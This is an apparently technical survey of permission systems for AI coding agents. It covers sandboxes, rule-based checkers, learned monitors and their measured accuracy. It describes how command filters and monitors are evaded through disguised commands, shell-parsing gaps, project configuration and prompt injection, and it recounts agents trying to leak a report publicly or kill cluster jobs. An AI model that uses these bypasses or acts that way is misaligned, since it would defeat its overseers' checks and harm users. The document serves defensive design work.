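The agents didn't know about the restrictions in advance and encountered them as ordinary errors. At the strictest level, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 combinations, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks were impossible under that policy. On the other 82, overall success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, mainly because more attempts ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution. Agents hardly ever gave up sooner.

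Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions interfered with the agents' work, but not how much security they provided. The restrictions may interfere less when a team sets them for its own project. The benchmark's tasks came from an unrestricted environment, and the researchers deliberately didn't add the hosts that particular tasks needed. The agents also couldn't ask a reviewer for an exception. But a team that chooses suitable limits and reviews exceptions is doing the maintenance that Anthropic described.

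### Letting a monitor open the network for one command

Much ordinary work needs the network. Installing a package means downloading it, and the sandbox can't check whether the user wanted that package. A person can approve each new host, but this brings back the prompts the sandbox was meant to reduce. Once approved, a host also stays open for at least the rest of the session, even to commands that don't need it.

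Claude Code's auto mode uses a narrower method that combines the sandbox with the learned monitor. Suppose the agent wants to run `npm install`, which downloads the packages a project uses.

1. Along with the command, Claude lists the hosts it needs beyond those already allowed, in this case `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The monitor reviews the command and the hosts together. It does this even if an allow rule covers `npm install`, because the rule approves the command and not its hosts.
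3. If the monitor approves, the proxy opens those hosts for that command alone, for as long as it runs.
4. The proxy checks each connection against the approved list without calling the model again.
5. If the command tries another host, the proxy refuses and names the host in the error. Claude can run the command again with that host added to the list, which requires another review.

The monitor can judge whether downloading packages fits the user's request, which the sandbox can't do. The command `npm install` doesn't show what every package's installer will do, but the sandbox's proxy blocks any installer that tries to send data to an unlisted host. The monitor could still approve a bad host. An organisation can guard against this by listing forbidden hosts, which an approval can't override, or by fixing the list of allowed hosts and switching off per-command additions.

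Even a correct list of permitted hosts can let data leak, because a host that provides data can also receive it. An agent allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to upload private code there. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the host and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic warns that broad permissions such as `github.com` can let data leak, and that a program may be able to disguise which host it is contacting. For stronger protection, it recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its own designs.

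### Harm inside the limits

An agent must be able to change the project it is working on, so it can also damage that project. For example, it can delete a day's uncommitted changes without leaving the sandbox. Codex's read-only `.git` folder protects the committed history, but it can't restore work the developer never committed. OpenAI therefore advises developers to commit their changes before handing over a task, and to commit often.

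Rules and monitors are still useful here. Auto mode's monitor has instructions to block actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. However, once the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default approves most sandboxed commands automatically, and in some sessions those commands also skip the monitor. A developer worried about losing work can add an ask rule for `git reset *`, which triggers a prompt even when the command is sandboxed but covers only one way of losing work.

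A sandboxed agent can also cause damage outside the sandbox later. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with write access to a project can still modify its code, even in a container or a virtual machine. If a prompt injection leads the agent to add a harmful line to a build script, the line may do nothing inside the sandbox but could cause harm when the developer runs the script in an ordinary terminal, or when a build server runs it with access to the company's passwords. To prevent this, someone has to review the change before the script is run outside the sandbox.

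Outside tools are harder to contain. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. A developer can restrict those too by running all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine. But local limits don't control what a remote service does with a request it accepts. In the customer database example, the single search and the bulk export go to the same permitted host, so only the database's own access controls or a check on the arguments can distinguish them.

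## What command text and tool names leave out

Checking an action's arguments helps only if they contain the fact that makes the action dangerous. The bulk export from the customer database includes its limit of 250,000, so a rule can check it. But the command `npm test` doesn't show what the project's test script does, because the script is in another file. A better parser or a longer list can fix a rule that misinterprets a command, but can't supply information missing from the command. Most of the gaps that vendors and researchers have documented involve both misinterpreted commands and missing information.

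### One program in several forms

A shell accepts many forms of the same command. It may allow different ways to name the program or order the options, and quotation marks in unusual places. A rule compares text, so its author has to foresee these variations.

The developer gets an unnecessary prompt if an allow rule misses a harmless variant of a command. When a deny rule misses a dangerous variant, Claude Code falls back on its other rules and the permission mode, which may let the command run.

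Rules about a command's arguments are especially fragile. Anthropic's example is an allow rule meant to let `curl` download only from GitHub. The rule stops matching if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with `https` instead of `http` or comes from a variable. Anthropic suggests blocking download programs in the shell and having Claude fetch pages through a separate tool, WebFetch, whose rules compare only the website's name. That block can also miss a variant, so Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox's network limits when the restriction has to hold.

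Tool names can also mislead unintentionally. Claude Code checks every file edit against rules for its Edit tool. It accepts a rule that names the Write tool and a folder but never applies it to edits, so a developer could believe a folder is protected when it isn't. In Cowork sessions in Anthropic's desktop app, Claude runs shell commands through a tool that isn't called Bash, the usual name. A deny rule for the whole Bash tool also covers that tool, but an allow rule for Bash doesn't.

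The usual remedy is to convert the variants to one standard form before comparing them. In PowerShell, the Windows shell, `ls`, `dir` and `gci` are short names for `Get-ChildItem`, and Claude Code treats them as the same command. CARE and AgentTrust do much more rewriting of this kind.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 250 disguised commands, made by applying five kinds of disguise to 50 dangerous commands, and on 250 harmless commands, some of which looked dangerous. The published scores imply that CARE's rules caught 222 of the disguised commands and blocked 33 of the harmless ones. A general-purpose model judging the same commands caught 245 but blocked 63 harmless ones. Rewriting clearly helps, though the test is weak evidence about other kinds of disguise.

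Neither auto mode's monitor, which judges a command's effect, nor a sandbox, which doesn't read the command, needs a list of variants.

### Programs that run other programs

Interpreters such as Python and Node run whatever program they receive. Package runners, remote login tools and container tools can also start other programs. A rule that checks only the outer program's name gives the same result for a unit test and a script that deletes a database.

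Developers often allow such programs anyway. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, 49.5% of active command-line users had a shell allow rule of their own. Anthropic also found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters that amount to nearly the same thing. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run nearly anything. If they are shares of the rule writers, about half did. The share of users with a shell allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

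These developers may just want fewer approval prompts. An agent working on a Python project may run Python hundreds of times, often with a different script or option, and one broad rule removes all of those prompts. But the rule also removes the check from the commands that most need it, so auto mode sets such rules aside.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for the software around a model, based on building a desktop agent program called Crewroom and testing ten others. One decision is how much a saved approval should cover. Saving the exact command is safest but leads to repeated prompts. Saving the beginning of the command reduces them, and the prompt can state what the approval covers. Saving approval for a whole tool permits everything the tool can do. For commands that leave the sandbox, Joshi describes the strictest choice, in which a saved approval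 applies only to an identical command.

Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Developers can still write broader rules by hand, and the 49.5% figure counts rules that users created manually.

A static classifier can also list programs known to start others, as Claude Code and CARE do, but many ordinary programs have this ability as a side feature. Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 69 entries from the GTFOBins catalogue of misusable programs, using only programs absent from the entries they had used to write rules. Their scores imply that CARE's rules caught 41 of the 69 and blocked 11 of 69 harmless commands. A model judging the same commands caught 61 and blocked 16 of the harmless ones. The model probably knew many of these programs from its training, while a rule writer had to learn about each one.

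A learned monitor can't judge a program it hasn't read. It can examine the code if the code is part of the command or if the agent wrote the script earlier in the session. If the script was already in the project, Claude Code's monitor may receive little more than its name, because Claude Code removes the results of file reads from the monitor's input. A sandbox limits what the script can do, whatever its code contains.

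### Behaviour set by the project or the environment

A familiar program with a narrow job can still behave differently in another folder, as `npm test` does. Git and many other developer tools also read settings from the project, and some of these settings name programs to run at certain points. A command that looks read-only can therefore start a program that isn't named in the command.

*CVE-2026-67623*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw of this kind in versions of the coding agent Mistral Vibe before 2.23.3. A repository's own configuration could make a routine status check run an attacker's program.

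The checker can inspect the surroundings as well as the command. Joshi describes a rule that treats a version-control command such as `status` or `log` as read-only only if all of these conditions hold:

- No option directs the command to another folder or configuration.
- The same command line doesn't change folder.
- The command line doesn't first create the version-control system's own files.
- Neither the folder nor any folder above it has a repository layout that the checker can't verify.

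The agent can still check the status of a normal repository without asking, but everything else leads to a prompt. Somebody has to work out similar conditions for each tool that reads project settings. Joshi notes that a tool for managing clusters can also run a program named in its configuration, even when it is only reading information.

The shell's environment can also affect what a command does. The `PATH` variable lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so changing it can alter which program a familiar name starts. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running a command that sets `PATH`, even if the rest of the command only reads.

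A project can also supply settings for the agent. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the developer accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, because they can only restrict the agent. Automated runs never show the dialog, so Anthropic advises developers to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run. It also provides options for ignoring the repository's settings, hooks and tool servers.

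Trust in a hook may stop being justified if its files change. Joshi suggests tying that trust to a fingerprint of the hook's configuration, so that any edit to the configuration cancels the approval. The fingerprint does not cover the script that the configuration names, so someone could change the script without cancelling the approval. Joshi marks this gap as unresolved.

Claude Code's monitor usually lacks the contents of project files that the agent didn't write, and Codex's reviewer rarely looks them up. A sandbox limits programs named in project files, except for Claude Code's hooks and local tool servers, which run outside it. The developer's decision to trust the folder matters most for those.

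### When the checker and the shell read the text differently

A static classifier has to predict how the shell will interpret a command. Before starting any program, the shell removes quotation marks, fills in variables and expands wildcards. If the shell interprets the command differently than predicted, the classifier may approve one command while the shell runs another. Nothing is missing from the text in this case, so the classifier could in principle get it right.

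This has happened repeatedly in real products. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) records that errors in parsing shell commands let attackers get past Claude Code's read-only check and run code until version 1.0.93 fixed the flaw. A mid-2026 survey by Adversa AI found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) reports five security advisories from mid-October 2026 about agent products that could run something other than what an approval step had checked.

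Joshi argues that a checker can't use the same interpretation of a command for both approval and refusal. Safe approval requires determining exactly what the shell will do, while reliable refusal requires catching anything that might be dangerous, including text the checker can't fully interpret. Joshi therefore describes a checker with a strict reader and a permissive reader.

The strict reader accepts only a small set of forms that it can interpret exactly as every supported shell would. The permissive reader looks for any sign of a forbidden program or target, and the checker applies deny rules to the permissive reader's output. If a command contains an unfamiliar construction but no sign of a forbidden action, the checker requests approval. A parsing error should therefore cause a prompt more often than an unwanted action.

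The strict reader should accept only syntax on a permitted list. A list of dangerous syntax would miss any construction that its author forgot or that a later version of the shell added. Codex similarly splits a script only if it consists of plain words and a few joining symbols.

Joshi suggests testing the strict reader by taking every form of command it approves and inserting unusual characters at each boundary between words. An altered command should run without a prompt only if the reader interprets every character exactly as the shell would. A team can automate this test and repeat it after every change to the parser.

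Crewroom doesn't yet meet this standard. Joshi scored it against a 30-item checklist and found that 11 items held, 14 didn't and 5 were untested. One of the failures was exact reading of shell commands. The scheme is a sensible design goal, but Joshi's tests don't show that anyone has fully achieved it. The scheme also leads to more prompts for odd but harmless commands.

The person who approves a command may misread it too. Invisible characters, or characters that reverse the direction of text, can make a command look different on screen from what the shell receives. Joshi recommends displaying such characters as visible codes and scrolling the prompt to the end of the command. The prompt should also show the checker's warning before the agent's description, since the agent may describe a dangerous command in calm terms.

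A learned monitor can often recognise a disguised command, as the model did in Liu and colleagues' test, but it can still mispredict what the shell will do. A sandbox avoids this problem, except where a text match decides whether a command may run outside the sandbox.

### Targets that become known only at run time

A command's risk often depends more on its target than on the program it runs. Liu and colleagues measured this by switching off CARE's path score, which rates the files that a command touches. CARE caught 167 of 220 dangerous commands with all its rules active, but only 116 without the path score. The number of harmless commands it blocked fell from six to five, out of 329.

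CARE can score only the paths it can find. A command may give its target as a variable or a wildcard, or read a list of targets from a file. The shell or the program fills in the real names when the command runs. Similarly, a web address doesn't show the final destination if it redirects to another site.

Claude Code doesn't guess in many of these cases. It prompts for approval if a command redirects its output to a name containing a wildcard. It also prompts if a command changes folder and then reads its input from a file named relative to the new folder, even if an allow rule covers that file. A broad rule can't approve a `find` command that reads its list of places to search from a file.

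Some commands don't name the files they act on. If a developer denies access to a file of passwords, Claude Code applies the rule to its own file tools, to shell commands it recognises as file readers, and to redirections. Anthropic warns that the rule doesn't cover commands that read files without naming them, or scripts that open the file.

On Windows, some paths also refer to files on another computer, and merely looking one up can send that computer the user's login credentials. Claude Code's file-reading tools therefore have a separate check for these paths. An allow rule can't skip the permission prompt for them, and in auto mode the user decides instead of the monitor.

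Even a correctly identified target can change between the check and the action. A symbolic link might point to a project file when the checker examines it and to a different file a moment later. When one of Claude Code's file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. CARE also follows links, but it finishes before a separate shell runs the command. Liu and colleagues say that CARE doesn't replace protection against this kind of change.

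A learned monitor has the same problem as a rule unless other software looks up the target for it. Auto mode's monitor at least has instructions to block deletions whose target is unclear.

A sandbox checks the path when a program tries to use it, so it doesn't have to predict the value of a variable or wildcard. It still needs careful rules, because a rule may protect a file's path without protecting its contents at another path. Joshi says that a sandbox protecting a path should also prevent programs from creating, renaming or removing that path and the folders above it, including paths that don't exist yet. Joshi labels these requirements as believed because the tests covered only parts of them. Network limits are less precise than file limits. A proxy that checks only host names can't distinguish a company's private repository from a public one on the same site.

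### Harm spread over several steps

An agent reorganising a project might copy a folder of images to a new location, then delete the original folder. Both commands are ordinary, and a developer could reasonably have allowed them. But if the disk filled up halfway through the copy, the deletion destroys the images that had not yet been copied.

A rule that checks each command separately can't detect this. CARE keeps no record of earlier commands, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't cover attacks staged over several commands, data that leaves in repeated small transfers, or changes to the environment that affect a later command. They point out that CARE still checks each step, so it may stop a sequence if one step looks dangerous enough by itself. That doesn't help with the images, because neither command looks dangerous enough by itself.

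Software can track some of an agent's earlier actions without a model. It could require approval for sending data after the agent has read untrusted content, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have discussed. It can also recognise when an agent retries a blocked action with another tool, as ClawSentry does. These methods work when someone has identified the dangerous combination in advance. A rule writer could add a rule for deleting a folder soon after copying it, but an agent can lose data in many other ways.

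A learned monitor is better suited to unfamiliar combinations of commands because it reads the session, but it still needs to see the relevant part. Claude Code's monitor would receive the copy command and the deletion, but not the error message from the failed copy, because it doesn't receive tool results. Codex's reviewer can receive relevant tool results, but both commands might run inside the sandbox, where it normally doesn't review them.

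A sandbox can stop a sequence of commands at any step that crosses its limits. If the commands gather private files and then try to send them to a forbidden host, the last step fails even if the earlier ones looked harmless. But a sandbox won't protect the images, because every step stays inside the project.

### The same command, wanted or unwanted

A rule can't classify some commands even when their text is clear, their target is known and their effect is predictable, because the right classification depends on what the user asked for. The force push is one example, and Anthropic's account of auto mode at the company includes two others.

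When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A developer might use that site every day, but publishing there would have leaked the report. In another session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer shutting down a cluster might want to run the same commands.

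Anthropic presented both cases as successes, so they illustrate why context is useful but don't show how often the monitor gets such decisions right. The monitor's most common failure is misreading consent.

Whether an action is authorised can also depend on who started the work. Joshi describes agents that continue after the user has left, or that start on a schedule or when another agent messages them. If the software records only that a person once wrote in the chat, it may treat all later work as having that person's authority. Joshi recommends deciding separately whether each turn, the work started by a new message, has a person's authority. When no person started the turn, the software should immediately refuse any action that needs approval.

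A fixed rule can apply this remedy, because the software can record the source of each message. Developers would have to give overnight jobs in advance all the permissions they need. But knowing that a person started the work doesn't show whether their request covers a particular command. To find that out, the software needs to ask the person or use a model to interpret the request.

An ask rule leaves the decision to the user, but it interrupts them even when they have already made their wishes clear. A deny rule blocks the wanted cases along with the unwanted ones. A sandbox can't help if the user's settings permit the action, since it applies the same limits to both sessions.

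### What each check covers

In the table, "covers" means that a check can get the information it needs, though it may still make mistakes. The sandbox column concerns harm outside the sandbox's limits, because a sandbox doesn't prevent damage to files that it lets the agent change. The monitor column describes a monitor that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions.

| What the text leaves out or obscures | Written rules | Learned monitor | Sandbox |
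|---|---|---|---|
| Other forms of the same program | Partly covers: known forms | Covers | Covers |
| Programs started by another program | Partly covers: listed programs | Partly covers: needs to read the inner program | Covers |
| Behaviour set by project files or the environment | Partly covers: known settings and combinations | Partly covers: may lack the files | Partly covers: some hooks and tool servers run outside |
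| Differences between the checker's and the shell's reading | Partly covers: strict parsing and a prompt when unsure | Partly covers: can also misread | Covers |
| Targets known only at run time | Partly covers: can ask when a target is unclear | Partly covers: needs someone to look up the target | Partly covers: precise for files, less so for network destinations |
| Harm spread over several steps | Misses, unless the software tracks a known sequence | Partly covers: depends on what history it receives | Partly covers: stops steps that cross a limit |
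| Whether the user wanted the action | Misses | Partly covers: can misread consent | Misses |

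## How an unknown command or tool should be treated

Suppose a company has written its own program, `publish-docs`, and an agent asks to run it. No vendor's list of safe or dangerous programs includes that name, so the rules don't cover it. The software still has to run the command, hold it or refuse it.

The classic advice on this choice comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for secure systems. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system grants access only if something explicitly permits it. Their reason is that mistakes are easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions. If someone forgets a permission, the system turns away a user who needs it and the user complains, but if someone forgets a prohibition, the system grants access that it shouldn't and nobody may notice.

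*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. But refusal isn't always safe, because a door that failed locked in both directions would trap customers in a fire. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be a sufficient default for connected devices, cars and planes.

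Refusing a coding agent's unknown command usually leaves the files unchanged. But if an agent has taken a service offline to change its database, and the program that restarts the service isn't on any list, refusing to run that program prolongs the outage.

### Three ways to end up without an answer

With `publish-docs`, the checker can read the command but has no information about the program. Someone can fix this by assessing the program and writing a rule for it.

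The line `npm test &&` fails for another reason. The program is familiar, but nothing follows the `&&`. Anthropic says Claude Code treats such a line as unparseable, so it isn't approved by rule even if the developer has allowed every `npm` command. Allowing more commands wouldn't help, but the agent could correct the line.

A check can also fail on a familiar, readable command. If Claude Code sends `git push` to the learned monitor and the server times out, the monitor returns no verdict, but retrying may be enough to get one.

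The classifier *shell_risk.rs*, published on the Rust documentation site docs.rs, sorts shell commands into four levels. It marks a command as needing approval if it can't parse the command, finds syntax it doesn't model, or doesn't recognise the program. This is consistent with fail-safe defaults, because in each case the classifier hasn't shown that the command is safe. It also returns a reason with each level. Without one, a developer might respond to a parse failure by writing a broader allow rule, which wouldn't fix the failure.

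### What to do with a name on no list

Current systems use one of five defaults for an unlisted command or tool: allow it, ask a person, deny it, give it a medium risk score, or send it to a model.

AgentTrust allows an action that matches none of its rules or risk patterns. This default is deliberate, and operators can change it to review. The argument for it is that most of an agent's commands are harmless and nobody can list them all. But allowing unknown actions is safe only to the extent that the rules cover the dangerous ones. Yang also tested a list of 50 dangerous patterns that allowed everything else. It raised no false alarms, but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions in one benchmark and 85.2% in another. AgentTrust's 170 rules, with the same default, missed 5.4% and 6.4%. Because Yang shaped the rules using both benchmarks, these figures are little evidence of how well the rules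 handle programs that nobody anticipated.

Asking the developer about an unknown command such as `publish-docs` makes sense when the developer knows what it does. The answer can also improve the list of rules. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex adds an approved command to its rules file as a new prefix rule. Claude Code asks in Manual mode. Docker's agent labels each call safe, destructive or unknown. It treats unknown calls exactly like destructive ones in all four of its modes, and asks about both in its "strict" and "balanced" modes.

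Denying unknown commands suits unattended work, where nobody can answer a prompt and the owner can list the necessary commands in advance. An unlisted command in a nightly job may mean that something has gone wrong. Docker's "restricted" mode and Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode both work this way. Recent versions of Claude Code also deny unapproved calls by default when a script starts the session.

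A model may recognise a program that the rule writers missed. It won't recognise a company's private program, but in auto mode it can still judge whether the user asked to publish documentation. Yang tried having DeepSeek-V3 judge every action that AgentTrust's rules hadn't blocked, then using the stricter of the two verdicts.

| | Rules alone | Rules and model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed, first benchmark | 5.4% | 0.8% |
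| Dangerous actions missed, second benchmark | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, first benchmark | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| False alarms, second benchmark | 2.1% | 4.8% |

In a pilot on the first benchmark, Yang consulted the model only when the rules had returned a warning or asked for review. This kept about 80% of the model's reduction in misses and about 30% of its additional false alarms. The rules alone had missed about seven dangerous actions, so most of these had apparently triggered a warning, which lets an action run, and perhaps one or two had passed without any warning. The permissive default therefore did little harm in this test, but the rules had been written with access to the test.

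### What a middling score does in practice

CARE gives an unlisted program a semantic score of 0.35, above a local write (0.15) and just below a network fetch (0.40). That looks cautious. But Liu and colleagues give the semantic score a weight of only 0.30, so an unlisted program with no other warning sign gets a total of:

```
0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105
```

The default threshold for a warning is 0.15, so CARE allows the command. The table makes the same calculation for other programs.

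| Program, with no other signal | Semantic score | Total | Default mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local write, such as `cp` | 0.15 | 0.045 | Allow | Allow |
| On no list | 0.35 | 0.105 | Allow | Warn |
| Network fetch, such as `curl` | 0.40 | 0.120 | Allow | Warn |
| Execution chain, such as `bash` | 0.60 | 0.180 | Warn | Warn |

Other evidence can raise the total, but a command substitution adds only 0.03, which leaves an unlisted program below the threshold. A sensitive file can add much more, depending on whether the program reads or writes it. For a file in `/etc/`, the total would be 0.135 if CARE treats the program as a reader, or 0.315 if as a writer. CARE distinguishes the two mainly by lists of program names, so this check is also weaker for an unlisted program.

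Liu and colleagues also tested a warning threshold of 0.10, with rules alone, so that every warning blocked the command. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Warning threshold | Dangerous commands caught (of 220) | Harmless commands blocked (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 167 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 213 | 76 |

The lower threshold also blocks unlisted programs with no other warning sign, network fetches, and anything else that scores between 0.10 and 0.15. It stopped 116 more commands, and 46 of them (40%) were dangerous. That matches the share of dangerous commands in the whole test, so a score in this range predicted danger no better than chance.

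Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues use a rate of 1% as an illustration, or 100 dangerous commands in 10,000. At that rate, the lower threshold would catch about 21 more dangerous commands and block about 2,100 more harmless ones. Blocking all of these automatically would be hard to justify, though the lower threshold might be acceptable if a fast model reviewed the extra cases.

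*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for finance agents that gave unknown tools an even lower score in one test. The system normally gives a tool a permission score from 0.10 to 0.80, but when the researchers tried it on an outside benchmark, they gave every tool missing from its registry a score of 0.04. They said they did this to avoid hand-coding the benchmark's tool names. That makes the test fairer, but the low score isn't a claim that unknown tools are safe.

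The low score was tolerable because FinHarness sends every tool call to a model anyway and uses the scores to choose which one. A stronger model takes over from a cheaper one when the last five scores add up to more than 1.0. Five calls to unregistered tools with no other warning sign add up to only 0.20, so the cheaper model reviews them all. In one test, a user asked for details of a GitHub account whose profile contained a planted instruction to find the user's bank payees and email them to a stranger. The payee search scored 0.04 and would have run if the score were the only check, but the cheaper model blocked it because it didn't fit the request.

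### A command that the checker can't parse

A command that the checker cannot parse can contain a dangerous operation that the checker would have blocked in a simpler form. Treating the command as merely unlisted would make the checker more lenient toward dangerous operations written in complicated syntax.

The classifier on docs.rs reads a command separately to decide whether to approve it and whether to refuse it, as Joshi recommends. For example, it doesn't approve commands joined by `||`, because the right-hand command runs only if the left-hand one fails. But it still searches for forbidden commands inside nested shells and other syntax that it doesn't approve. The list of forbidden commands is deliberately short, and ambiguous cases go to a person.

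When CARE can't parse a command, it denies the command if it finds a high-risk word and otherwise continues scoring it. In a test of 65 dangerous Bash commands, its parser failed on 11%, including some with deeply nested syntax. Liu and colleagues count these failures as refusals. The test doesn't show what happens when a dangerous command fails to parse and contains no high-risk word.

Claude Code usually asks about commands it can't parse. If the unparsed part could delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, it treats the command as such a deletion, even if `rm` doesn't appear on the line, and no allow rule can approve it. In a terminal session in auto mode, the developer has two minutes to respond before Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately until the developer sends a new message.

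Such refusals can cause little disruption, because the agent can often rewrite the command. If a deletion takes its targets from another command's output, Anthropic has Claude run the inner command first and then delete the exact paths it prints. The checker can then read the targets, and no person has to interpret the original line. Rewriting doesn't help with `publish-docs`, because that command can't be made any simpler.

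### A check that returns no verdict

Running an action after its check has failed breaks complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles. Wagner's *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarises it as the requirement to check every access to every object for authority. A system can follow this principle and still allow unlisted programs, as long as it has checked them against its rules.

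AgentTrust allows an action that matches no rule, but sends an action for review if the model judge times out, returns an unreadable answer or has no access key, or if the checker itself crashes. It gives its reports on these failed checks a confidence of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for an action that matched no rule.

Claude Code denies an action if its server reviews the session but returns no verdict on that action, perhaps because the response ended early. It can end the turn after ten such responses in a row. If the server doesn't review the session, for example because a company's network gateway strips out the request, Claude Code sends its own requests to the monitor. If the monitor is unavailable for the final review of a second agent's work, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. By then, the second agent's actions have already gone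 through the usual checks.

A small coding choice can determine whether a command runs when the model's reply is unreadable. CARE denies the command. Liu and colleagues compared CARE with two systems that asked the same model about every command, and both let the command run after an unreadable reply. An attacker who could garble the model's answer would get past those two systems without having to make the model judge the command safe. But if a system denies commands by default, an outage can stop the agent's work.

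A request for human review also leaves an action without a verdict if no human is there to review it. Jia and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safety scanners, on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate finance tasks. During the attacks, one scanner requested human review at 158 of 311 steps and never blocked a step outright. The test had no human reviewer, so they calculated the results under two interpretations.

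| Meaning given to "ask a human" | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks approved |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent and continue | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| Block | 5.6% | 26.2% |

They calculated the second row from the logs of the first run, without running the agent again. Even so, a setting that many operators might overlook made more difference than most changes to a scanner would. Software that can ask a person needs a second default for when nobody answers.

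### When asking is worth the interruption

If the person always spots a harmful action, asking is worthwhile when:

```
chance of harm × loss if it happens > cost of asking
```

Suppose each approval prompt takes a developer one minute, including the time to get back to work. An unlisted program has a 1% chance of doing harm, and the harm would take an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, to repair. The expected loss from running it is 0.01 × 480, or 4.8 minutes, so the software should ask first. If the worst outcome were a 20-minute rebuild, the expected loss would be only 0.2 minutes, and the software should run the program without asking. When a whole day is at stake, asking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 480, or about 0.2%.

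But people stop reading prompts carefully when they get too many. To see the effect, suppose an agent attempts 10 clearly risky actions a day, each with a 2% chance of making the developer lose 480 minutes. It also attempts 90 unlisted actions, each with a 0.3% chance of the same loss. The expected daily loss is 96 minutes from the risky actions and 129.6 minutes from the unlisted ones. The table gives times in minutes per day.

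| Policy | Harmful actions the developer stops | Expected loss prevented | Time spent on prompts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 10 risky actions | 90% | 86 | 10 | 76 |
| Ask about all 100, with attention unchanged | 90% | 203 | 100 | 103 |
| Ask about all 100, with attention reduced | 30% | 68 | 100 | −32 |

Each prompt about an unlisted action takes a minute and prevents an expected loss of about 1.3 minutes, so it is worthwhile on its own. But together, these prompts make the developer careless about the risky actions too. The last policy prevents less loss than asking about only 10 actions, even before counting the developer's time. The drawbacks of a prompt therefore include its effect on how carefully people read the others, which a calculation for a single command leaves out.

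With the same invented figures, a model that caught 80% of the harmful actions and took two seconds per action would prevent about 180 minutes of loss and add about three minutes of waiting. False alarms would reduce that benefit, but the model's accuracy wouldn't decline from fatigue during the day. A sandbox also helps by reducing the possible loss. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* that when no rule matches, Codex falls back on its approval policy, which would normally let `publish-docs` start inside the sandbox.

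### The case against both strict and loose defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for strict defaults depends on people noticing and correcting wrongful refusals. Developers who use coding agents do notice them, but often respond by allowing far too much. Someone tired of approving variants of one Python command may allow every Python command, as many Claude Code users have done. That broad permission is the kind of mistake that can go unnoticed. Pressing `A` at a confirmation prompt in Docker's agent allows even more, because it switches the session to "autonomous" mode, in which every call runs unless a rule or another mandatory check stops it.

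Loose defaults avoid this pressure, but they let through the actions that nobody has assessed. The CARE results suggest that unfamiliar programs aren't especially dangerous in a fixed set of test commands. That may not hold under attack, because an attacker who knows the default can deliberately choose an unlisted program.

The better default also depends on whether the unknown action is a local command or a call to a remote tool. Agents can write endless different commands, but a sandbox can limit the damage from most of them, so running an unlisted command inside a tight sandbox is often reasonable. A sandbox gives much less protection against a remote tool. But a server offers a finite list of tools, so a developer can assess each one when connecting the server and have the software ask about any tool that appears later. This stricter default is more practical for remote tools because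 it produces far fewer prompts than asking about every new command.

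## What the measurements show for rules, models and people

Sending an unknown action to a person or a model helps only if they judge it well. In 2026, vendors and researchers tested people, models and several sets of written rules. The most useful studies tested different kinds of check on the same actions.

### Rules and models on the same 549 commands

Liu and colleagues ran CARE and nine other checks on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless shell commands. Most of the dangerous commands came from two public collections of simulated attacks, and most of the harmless ones from a collection of everyday commands with English descriptions.

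Their main measure was F1, a score that falls with each dangerous command missed and each harmless one blocked. With its model switched on, CARE caught 167 dangerous commands, missed 53 and blocked 3 harmless ones:

```
F1 = (2 × caught) / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)
   = (2 × 167) / (2 × 167 + 53 + 3) = 0.8564, or 85.64%
```

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | F1 | Average time |
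|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| ClawGuardSim (rules) | 24.6% | 0.3% | 39.27% | 0.02 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 57.3% | 0.3% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
| CARE, rules alone | 75.9% | 1.8% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with a model for doubtful cases | 75.9% | 0.9% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |
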